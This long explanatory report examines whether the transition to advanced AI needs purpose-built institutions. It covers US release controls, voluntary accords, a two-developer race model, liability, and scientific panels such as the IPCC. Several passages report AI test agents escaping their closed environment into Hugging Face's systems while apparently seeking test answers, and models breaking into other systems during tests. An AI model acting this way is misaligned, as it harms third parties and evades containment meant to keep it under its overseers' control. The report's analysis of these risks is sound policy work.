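# Institutions for the transition to advanced AI: whether they must be designed on purpose, and which forms have been proposed

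## What a secure and equal transition means, and what counts as designing an institution

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, and the systems now approaching that level. The transition is the period in which companies and states develop such systems and spread them through the economy, science and government. Many researchers, several AI companies and some governments hold that the transition will be neither safe nor fair unless somebody builds new institutions for it. They have proposed dozens, from scientific panels and inspectorates to laboratories that states would share. Others expect markets and existing laws and agencies to adapt, or think that a powerful new central body would add dangers of its own. The dispute concerns choices people are already making about who decides whether a developer trains a frontier model (one of the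 most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), who tests it, who can hold it back and who gets to use it.

### Who decides now

Developers decide whether and when to train their models. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, had planned to start pre-training its next model in November 2026. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei delayed the start until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. He also paused the general release of new advanced models and called the delay a proactive step, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also decides when to resume. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News,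 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

The US government has, however, restricted the release of new models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both off for everybody that night. At the end of the month the department relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Secretary said officials had spent the intervening two weeks making sure of the model's "alignment" with US interests. Also in June, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI complied,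 though the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) notes that it objected to this becoming the long-term default.

Testing falls somewhere between the two. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order does not define which models it covers and that the scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big companies have read it and most open-source developers have not. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models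 the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

So a handful of executives and officials in one country settle most of it. That matters because of what the models can do. The June order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Scripps News reports that models have since broken into other companies' systems during tests, and UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of the report on the slowdown, adds intrusions into US and Australian government websites and an attack on Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. It also mentions reports that Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but that claim warrants caution until mathematicians have checked a proof. It is harder to establish how fast the models are improving. Anthropic will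 now wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait, initially of roughly 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help improve its successor. Waits of that length only make sense if a model can speed up work on the next one within weeks. OpenAI proposes to publish each model's perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate the figure differently, so it is a poor guide to which laboratory is ahead.

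### Secure, and equal in three ways

A secure transition is one without catastrophic accident, catastrophic misuse, loss of human control or seizure of power. Measures against the first three dangers can make a seizure of power more likely. A government that decides who gets the strongest models can keep them away from hackers, but it could also secretly give them to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuse them to the Democratic National Committee. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, gives this hypothetical example. Any president could use the same control over access in this way.

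An equal transition is one in which people widely share access to the systems, the income from them, and a say in decisions about them. A transition can easily be equal in one of these respects and not in the others. When the Commerce Department relented, users around the world got Fable 5 back, so access was fairly equal. But whatever Anthropic earns from the model belongs to its shareholders, and investors put $81.3 billion into the company when it went public in November. Users also had no say, since one government and one company settled both the ban and its end. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives an elected government some control over large developers, but the duties it imposes concern safety and transparency, so it doesn't make models cheaper or pay anyone a dividend.

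Each of the three also has a weak version that can be mistaken for the real one. On access, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that poorer societies face much deeper obstacles than getting hold of a model, including a lack of education, infrastructure and a local industry able to use it. On a say in decisions, Maas and Villalobos's literature review, *International AI Institutions* (2023), cites a complaint by the legal scholar Michael Veale and others that organisers of AI initiatives invite participants from the Global South without giving them the resources or reforms they would need to affect the outcome. Opinion polls give people even less of a say. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development, according to polling that Wiblin cites in support of new legislation in *A plan for how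 the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Bills for compulsory audits and tests before deployment exist, but Tam notes in *United States* that none had become law by November.

Security and equality can conflict, though a good deal of writing about "beneficial AI" treats them as one goal. In the June ban, for example, officials cut access for foreigners in the name of security. Ho and colleagues see the same conflict in any body that distributes powerful general-purpose systems, because the better it does its job, the more widely it may spread the means of misuse. They also argue that offering access as a reward to states that accept safety rules could serve both goals. Whether the goals conflict or support each other in a given institution depends on its rules.

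### Bodies, rules and habits

An institution is a lasting body or set of rules with a mandate, members, a way of deciding and a source of funds. Maas and Villalobos, who write only about international bodies, use the word about as broadly, counting formal organisations such as the World Health Organization, small treaty secretariats, and loose groups of states such as the G7. Announcements tend to leave out some of the four parts of the definition, so each is worth checking. Executive Order 14409, for example, calls for a clearinghouse for information on AI-related cyber threats. The order gives it a mandate and names the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two other federal offices to form it. But the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget, so its source of funds is unclear.

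Designing an institution deliberately means fixing its mandate and rules in advance for a stated purpose. This is narrower than regulating. A regulation imposes duties, and existing courts or agencies may be enough to enforce them. New York has done both. Its RAISE Act regulates developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue by requiring them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act*, the state has also designed two new institutions. One is an office to implement the act, and the other is a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced systems independently.

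The voluntary accord that Trump and six AI firms signed in September is harder to classify. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An internal team and an external auditor are due by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. An independent committee of each company's board is also due to meet by the end of January to review compliance. The accord is deliberate enough to count as designed, but each company hires its own auditor and answers to a committee of its own board, and no common body makes decisions. On the four-part definition, the accord is closer to a set of parallel promises than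 to an institution.

Two proposals that came out within hours of each other on 30 November differ in the same way. Amodei wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with a regulator able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. He leaves much undecided, including the threshold at which these duties would begin, but he does say who would enforce them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want a movable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which a company could pass only after showing that it has safeguards for the next level. UA.News observes that they leave open what role the government would play and what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

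Institutional practice can also develop without a plan, as the present American system of release decisions did. In June, *Trump's shadow AI policy*, published by Axios, described that system as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A clause in the executive order rules out reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a power it already had to take Anthropic's models off the market. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. The administration calls the scheme voluntary, and on paper it is. The episode gives some support to those who doubt that new institutions are necessary, since officials acted quickly without them. But no one outside the group making the decision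 knew what standard Fable 5 had to meet, which supports the case for designing institutions.

Internationally, Maas and Villalobos distinguish five ways to proceed:

1. A state regulates AI at home and relies on the effects abroad, as with export controls on chips.
2. States apply existing international law and institutions to AI as they stand.
3. They adapt existing institutions, for instance by giving the G20 a committee on AI.
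4. They create new institutions on the model of older ones.
5. They create institutions of a kind that has no precedent.

Supporters of new institutions argue for the last two, and their opponents mostly defend one of the others. The two groups overlap somewhat. A state that regulates alone may found a new domestic agency to do it, and rewriting an old organisation's mandate for AI can be as deliberate as founding a new one. Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing bodies should fill the roles they describe. Maas and Villalobos focus on new bodies, but they warn that states have recently preferred to extend old norms and adapt old institutions, and that proposals based on decades-old models tend to take too little account of how much has changed.

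### Four functions

Nearly all the proposed institutions would do one of four jobs: find out what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, conduct research or build models jointly, check that developers and states keep to agreed rules, or share access or income.

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, published their scheme of eight finer functions and four model institutions. Their Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts to a common view of opportunities and risks, so it belongs under finding out. Their AI Safety Project would gather researchers, computing power and access to companies' models in one place. It belongs under building, although it would mainly produce knowledge about safety. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states adopt them and possibly monitor compliance, so it belongs under checking.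 The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to societies that commercial developers serve badly, so it belongs mostly under sharing, and partly under building when it develops its own systems.

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven institutional models. Four match a function directly or nearly: scientific consensus-building (finding out), joint research (building), enforcement of standards (checking) and distribution of benefits (sharing). Policy coordination also fits under checking. Political consensus-building comes a step earlier, when states settle the norms that an inspector might later apply. Emergency response doesn't fit well under any one function, because early warning is a way of finding out but countermeasures are not. Neither typology has a separate place for public testing institutes, whose own staff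 measure AI models. Ho and colleagues treat evaluation partly as safety research and partly as monitoring.

In the table, "none in 2023" means that Ho and colleagues listed no existing international body for the task.

| Function | Form | Historical model | Existing body that does part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | OECD and Global Partnership on AI |
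| Finding out | Testing institute | None in either typology | New York's centre at Binghamton |
| Building | Shared research laboratory | CERN; the ITER fusion project | None in 2023 |
| Building | Joint development project | Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946 and never created | None in 2023 |
| Checking | Inspection body | International Atomic Energy Agency; International Civil Aviation Organization | ISO and IEC for standards; none in 2023 for monitoring |
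| Sharing | Distribution body | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria | None in 2023 |

Ho and colleagues also rated whether each function serves each goal, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". Only building consensus gets a "yes" for both spreading beneficial technology and safe development. Safety research and the development of frontier models are the only functions without a "yes". These are judgements from 2023, and a "maybe" does not rule a function out, but the most expensive proposals rely on the functions with the least confident ratings. The goals are also lopsided, because spreading technology is about access, and none of the eight functions is to redistribute income or give the public a vote. Maas and Villalobos complain that most of the proposals they read are vague and do not work out what attributes an institution would need to do what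 its supporters want.

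## Whether security requires institutions designed on purpose

Supporters of new institutions often go straight from the dangers of advanced AI to the body they want somebody to found. Several steps lie in between, and people who agree about the dangers can disagree about the steps. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI carries risks that fall on everyone, including people who have no dealings with the developer.
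2. Developers in competition take less care than would be best for everyone.
3. Existing law and voluntary promises do not close that gap.
4. Institutions designed on purpose can close it.
5. Those institutions must exist before the danger does.

Anyone who accepts all five claims should conclude that a secure transition requires institutions designed on purpose. Someone who accepts only the first three should agree that something is missing, but could still think that a new body would make matters worse, or that it is too soon to know what the body should do.

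### Who bears the risk

The clearest case of a risk falling on outsiders came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The AI agents under test broke out of their closed environment and into Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and that OpenAI had disabled safeguards it uses on its products. Hugging Face had no part in the test but bore some of the cost, which economists call an externality.

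In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower progress, Amodei (2026) concedes that the July swarm hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some of his staff fear far worse. An opinion piece in Common Dreams quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

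Yann LeCun thinks this is nonsense. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply worried about AI. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the incidents were entirely preventable. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and nobody can measure the chance of extinction well enough to settle the disagreement.

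The first premise doesn't depend on that figure, because it requires only serious harm to people who had no say in the experiment, and even a preventable failure can cause that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that such harms cross borders. The dispute about extinction matters more for deciding how much cost and intrusion to accept from an institution.

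### A race between two developers

Whether competition makes developers careless is easier to see with numbers, all of them invented here. Two developers race for a prize worth 100 to the winner. A disaster costs each of them 100, and then nobody gets the prize. Each can be careful or fast:

- If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 5%.
- If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 20%.
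- If both are fast, the odds of winning are even again, and the chance of disaster is 35%.

A developer's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning without a disaster, minus 100 times the chance of a disaster. When both are careful, each gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5. A fast developer with a careful rival gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 44, and the rival gets 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. When both are fast, each gets 0.65 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.35 × 100 = −2.5.

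| One developer's payoff | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 42.5 | −4 |
| Fast | 44 | −2.5 |

Each developer gains 1.5 by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast, and each ends up with −2.5 instead of the 42.5 it could have had if both had gone slowly. This can happen even if neither is stupid or wicked. If a disaster would also inflict a loss of 1,000 on the rest of the world, the expected loss to outsiders rises from 50 to 350 when both go fast, and neither developer includes that loss in its calculation.

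One remedy is to penalize going fast. If the expected penalty is above 1.5, being careful becomes the better choice whether the rival is careful or fast. An inspector who catches one offender in ten would need to set the fine above 15.

Better knowledge of how much a disaster would harm them could also make developers careful. Going fast raises a developer's chance of winning safely by 16.5 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 15 points, whatever its rival does. If the prize is worth 100, a developer does better by being careful once it believes it would lose more than 110 in a disaster, since 15% of 110 is 16.5. Research that convinced both developers that they would lose that much would make both careful without an inspector, and the chance of disaster would fall from 35% to 5%. If it convinced only one, the other would keep going fast, and the chance would fall only to 20%.

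The penalty is small only because of the numbers chosen. If the prize doubles to 200, the gain from speed rises from 1.5 to 18, so the penalty has to be twelve times as large. An institution strong enough for today's AI industry could therefore be too weak if the industry becomes richer.

Rivalry also makes knowledge a weaker remedy. Suppose each developer counts a safe win by its rival as a loss of 20, perhaps because it distrusts the rival. Then it must believe that it would lose more than 152 in a disaster, where 110 was enough before. This may be why people who sincerely fear AI go on building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says one reason not to stop is the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

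*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a more general version. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project then ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team also has a level of enmity *e*, which is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero when µ is at least *en*. When µ and *e* are both 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5 and µ stays at 1, two teams take no risks.

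Their most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams and µ and *e* still at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if every team knows every team's capability. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Knowledge of the hazard, by contrast, made the two invented developers more careful. The effect of a transparency rule may therefore depend on what it discloses. OpenAI's proposal to publish each model's perplexity could backfire if the figure did show which laboratory was ahead, whereas a register of accidents would mostly show developers how dangerous the work is.

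Both models leave out any commercial reward for care. A commenter on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* points out that a system needs some safety features to work in the real world. Amodei goes further and believes in a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and rivals copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. In the two-developer game, a reward for care worth more than 1.5 would have the same effect as a penalty.

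That is a good objection, and some evidence below supports it. But Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, which draws others into the race to build it as well as the race on safety. Customers and recruits can also reward only the care they can see. And Amodei no longer thinks the reward is enough, since he now asks for legislation.

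### What promises and existing law achieved in 2026

After the July incident, disclosure worked fairly well. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since disclosed other hacking incidents. Detection, which disclosure depends on, went badly. According to Common Dreams, the attack ran for days before the victim raised the alarm.

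Amodei's September essay was the high point for self-regulation. He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with an employee's access who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, which is roughly how the race to the top is supposed to work. By November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

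It has worked less well on speed. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding back a release would not have helped Hugging Face, since the July agents escaped during a test. Amodei also admits that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He presumably means competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. If so, existing law is an obstacle to the voluntary remedy.

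Amodei's essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that gave the campaign for a slower pace its slogan. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had already called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, but the call had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. This time the heads of several companies that would have to slow down agree with the demand in principle. That is real progress, but open letters are not binding, so none of them has to act on it.

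At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which reflects part of this mood. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and after release, and to make sure they do not break into other systems. Covering training was important because the July incident happened during training. The signatories also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

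But the accord sets no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and no formal means of enforcement, and it doesn't address the pace of development. It may make carelessness more embarrassing, but whether that is worth more than 1.5 in the game depends on how much each company's auditor publishes.

Anthropic's delay of its next training run is the best evidence that a company will give something up for caution. In September, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it called for a slowdown, and the company did delay the run after the sale. But Anthropic is one careful developer among several, and in the invented game, having one careful developer leaves the chance of disaster at 20%.

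Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the bloc's existing AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. American officials have less law to rely on. The June executive order asked developers for 30 days of early access. An earlier draft had asked for 90, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

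In Congress, one bipartisan bill would require independent evaluation and prompt reporting of serious incidents. A stronger bill would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. A third would ban superintelligence outright. The House then recessed to campaign for the midterm elections, so Common Dreams expected no serious consideration of the bills before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

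Ordinary liability law deserves more attention in this debate. If the two invented developers each had to pay half of the outsiders' loss of 1,000, a disaster would cost each of them 600 and both would be careful, with no new institution. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when this approach succeeds. It works well where the company understands the risk better than a regulator would, but badly where the harm exceeds what the company can pay or where victims can't prove who caused it. Liability could therefore deal with many break-ins, but it offers little protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

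On the whole, the record supports the third premise for the largest risks. The support is weaker than it looks, because most of the promises are only a few months old and the accord's deadlines run until the end of January.

### Whether a designed institution would do better

LeCun would say that the record shows only bad engineering. He told Forlini that the closed test environments were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the July incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. If they are right, the remedy is competent engineers and accountable managers. New rules might even make things worse. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports LeCun's worry that large companies will shape them to keep out new competitors.

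LeCun's diagnosis may well be correct, but an institution would still be needed. Societies have bridge and aircraft inspectors because engineering failures are preventable. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, agrees with LeCun that it is a mistake to blame the agents. She wrote on LinkedIn that a system's deceptive behaviour is evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards. From this she draws the opposite conclusion to his, that developers should have to test before release, report incidents and pay for foreseeable harm. In October around 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first. LeCun did not sign, though much of the letter is about fixing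 leaky test environments.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a method is invented, developers must turn it into products, and organisations then take decades to rebuild their work around those products. Electric motors, for example, made factories much more productive only after owners redesigned the buildings. In high-risk fields such as medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further, which leaves time to find faults.

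They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can still do little harm if nobody gives it wide permissions, and engineers already know how to limit permissions, monitor systems and shut them down. On races, they cite self-driving cars, where Waymo's cautious programme outlasted those of Uber and Cruise, which ended after serious accidents. Being first is also worth less if use spreads slowly. In the two-developer game, lowering the prize from 100 to 90 would make care the better choice.

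Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such a policy creates single points of failure and concentrates power. They prefer resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, so that a failure in one place does little damage. This includes accident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and several regulators rather than one. So they accept a fair amount of deliberate design, though they oppose licensing schemes and central control.

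Events in 2026 challenge one part of this case. Slow adoption protects the public from products, but the July agents were not a product. They did their damage inside a developer's testing programme, where their use did not depend on adoption by a hospital or factory. AI companies also adopt their own models faster than anyone else does. Amodei writes in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that models now write most of the code at major AI companies, four years after they could barely write a coherent line. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had failed to apply the ordinary security they recommend, but that returns to the question of who makes sure that a developer applies it.

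The older idea that good order often grows without a designer lies behind both positions. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts needed for good economic decisions are scattered among millions of people, many of whom could not write down what they know. No planner can collect these facts, but prices let people adjust to one another anyway. He later made a similar argument about law, which judges develop case by case. In AI, the engineers who run a test environment know whether it leaks, but a treaty drafter does not. The use of outside evaluators, which began as one company's promise and spread to an accord among six, is a small example of a rule that grew by imitation.

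Hayek himself recognized limits to this. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted rules on poisonous substances and said that prices fail where smoke or noise harms people other than the owner of the property it comes from. AI disasters are such a case if the first premise is true. Learning by trial and error also requires that people survive the errors.

Elinor Ostrom's work is harder to answer, because she studied people who could have ruined a shared resource but did not. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official enforced the rule and kept half of each fine. The system lasted for centuries without a state agency. Six frontier companies that deal with one another constantly might seem well placed to copy it.

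But in Törbel, the rule was made by the people who would have suffered from overgrazing, whereas Hugging Face had no vote on how OpenAI ran its tests. Törbel also had somebody who could levy fines, which the OpenAI case lacks. Ostrom's work is good evidence that users can write rules without a distant authority, and that such rules need monitoring and penalties. Because her villagers designed their institution on purpose, her work is far stronger evidence against central control than against design.

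A designed body might still fail. Tests of AI models are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and that nobody can foresee every way a system might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The biggest countries can also stop an institution from working. Until October the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models. A former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, writes in IPS Journal that its agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax unravelled after Trump took the United States out.

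The game suggests that inspectors can give developers a reason to take care without certifying that a model is safe. They need only a decent chance of catching a developer who skips agreed precautions, such as a sealed test environment or a required wait. Amodei gives embedded evaluators a similar job. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he describes them as checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Whether inspectors could do the same across borders depends on verification methods, which are much less settled.

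So the fourth premise is plausible in a limited form. Designed institutions can help deter known carelessness, but they can't yet ensure safety when a careful developer doesn't know what it has built. A body that can also decide who gets the strongest models brings back the danger of a seizure of power. That danger is much smaller if the body only inspects precautions.

### Whether the institution must come first

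Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." David Collingridge had described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology's course while it is young, but by the time they know what harm it will do, it has become too entrenched to change easily.

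Rules on computing power show how quickly a fixed number can become outdated. Many proposed treaties would regulate models whose training exceeds a set amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the loosest is ten thousand times the strictest. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so some researchers want the threshold revised every couple of months. A treaty that needs ratification for each change could not keep up. Established companies can cope with an outdated rule more easily than newcomers can, which is the concern LeCun raised.

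Amodei supports pacing, but he thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during the pause. This suggests that his own proposals might have been wrong if adopted three years earlier.

Governments have also built institutions after a crisis. The article in IPS Journal cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The article uses them to argue that governments can move quickly when they want to. They are also evidence against the fifth premise, because in both cases the problem came first and the institution still did useful work.

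AI may leave less time to respond. Oil importers founded the energy agency about a year after the embargo of 1973 began, which was very fast for diplomacy. Amodei fears that a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet 6 to 12 months from September. He could easily be wrong about the date, but a body that takes a year to set up after the first such event would help only with the second. That delay is tolerable for expensive break-ins, since companies and governments can recover and learn from them, but not for a permanent loss of control. The fifth premise is therefore strongest for irreversible disasters, whose likelihood is also the most disputed.

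A legislature can reduce the risk of acting too early if it creates the body first and lets it set thresholds later. The body would need access to developers, trained staff and a legal power to stop dangerous work before an emergency, but it would not need a permanent threshold. The EU did something like this when it let its AI Office revise the threshold in the AI Act. The drawback is that this gives the body more discretion. If lawmakers grant the power but leave the standard open, developers may have no published standard to meet, as was the case for Anthropic in June.

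## Scientific panels that assess the evidence

A legislature that creates a safety body before setting thresholds needs advice on what the evidence supports. Developers could benefit from the same advice. In the two-developer game, both became careful once research convinced them that a disaster would harm them enough.

A scientific panel is a group of experts who read the published research, judge how strong the evidence is and report to governments. They do not run their own tests. To find out whether a model can help someone break into a power station, they look for existing studies, whereas the staff of a testing institute would test the model. Panels also do not decide what governments will do. States bargain over that in negotiating forums, where they may take on obligations.

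### How the climate panel writes a report

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports, mostly unpaid. Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), they work roughly as follows:

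1. Experts draft an outline, and the member governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau, a committee of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors assess the published literature and write the chapters. They do no new research for the report.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. An earlier version of the IPCC's procedures allows eight weeks for a normal expert review. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. If a significant scientific disagreement remains, these editors must see that an annex describes it, according to the IPCC (2024) guidance on author roles.
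5. Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. The authors are in the room and can object to wording that the chapters don't support.
6. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each line. An IPCC (2024) factsheet explains that authors may then change a chapter's substance only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and must list those changes in writing.

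This takes a lot of people. The 2013 volume on physical science had 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 other contributors. Delegates then spent four days in Stockholm on the summary.

A government that has approved every sentence of a report's summary finds it hard to disown the findings later, though it can still decline to endorse them. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier. They were willing to "note" the report, and they didn't offer a rival account of the science.

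Government approval takes time and gives governments some influence over the text. The IPCC's sixth round of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. *Politics of approval*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, traces how governments try to shape a report from the election of the bureau onwards, through the outline, the nomination of authors and the reviews, until the approval session, their last chance to do so. In 2014, delegates in Berlin cut figures showing emissions by countries' income group from a summary, though the full report kept them.

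The wording is also cautious. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that humans had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and called human influence "unequivocal" only in 2021. Better evidence explains much of this shift in wording. But the historian Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to underestimate several climate changes because they feared looking alarmist.

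A scientific panel doesn't need line-by-line approval. The assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, don't use it, and neither do the two panels that now assess AI.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in a resolution called *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others.

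Choosing the panel's members caused more disagreement. The resolution told the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to hold an open call and recommend 40 experts, with no more than two from any country or employer and none from the UN's staff. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest. Guterres said he drew his list from more than 2,600 candidates whom three UN bodies had reviewed. The United States representative, quoted in the Inquirer, complained of "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

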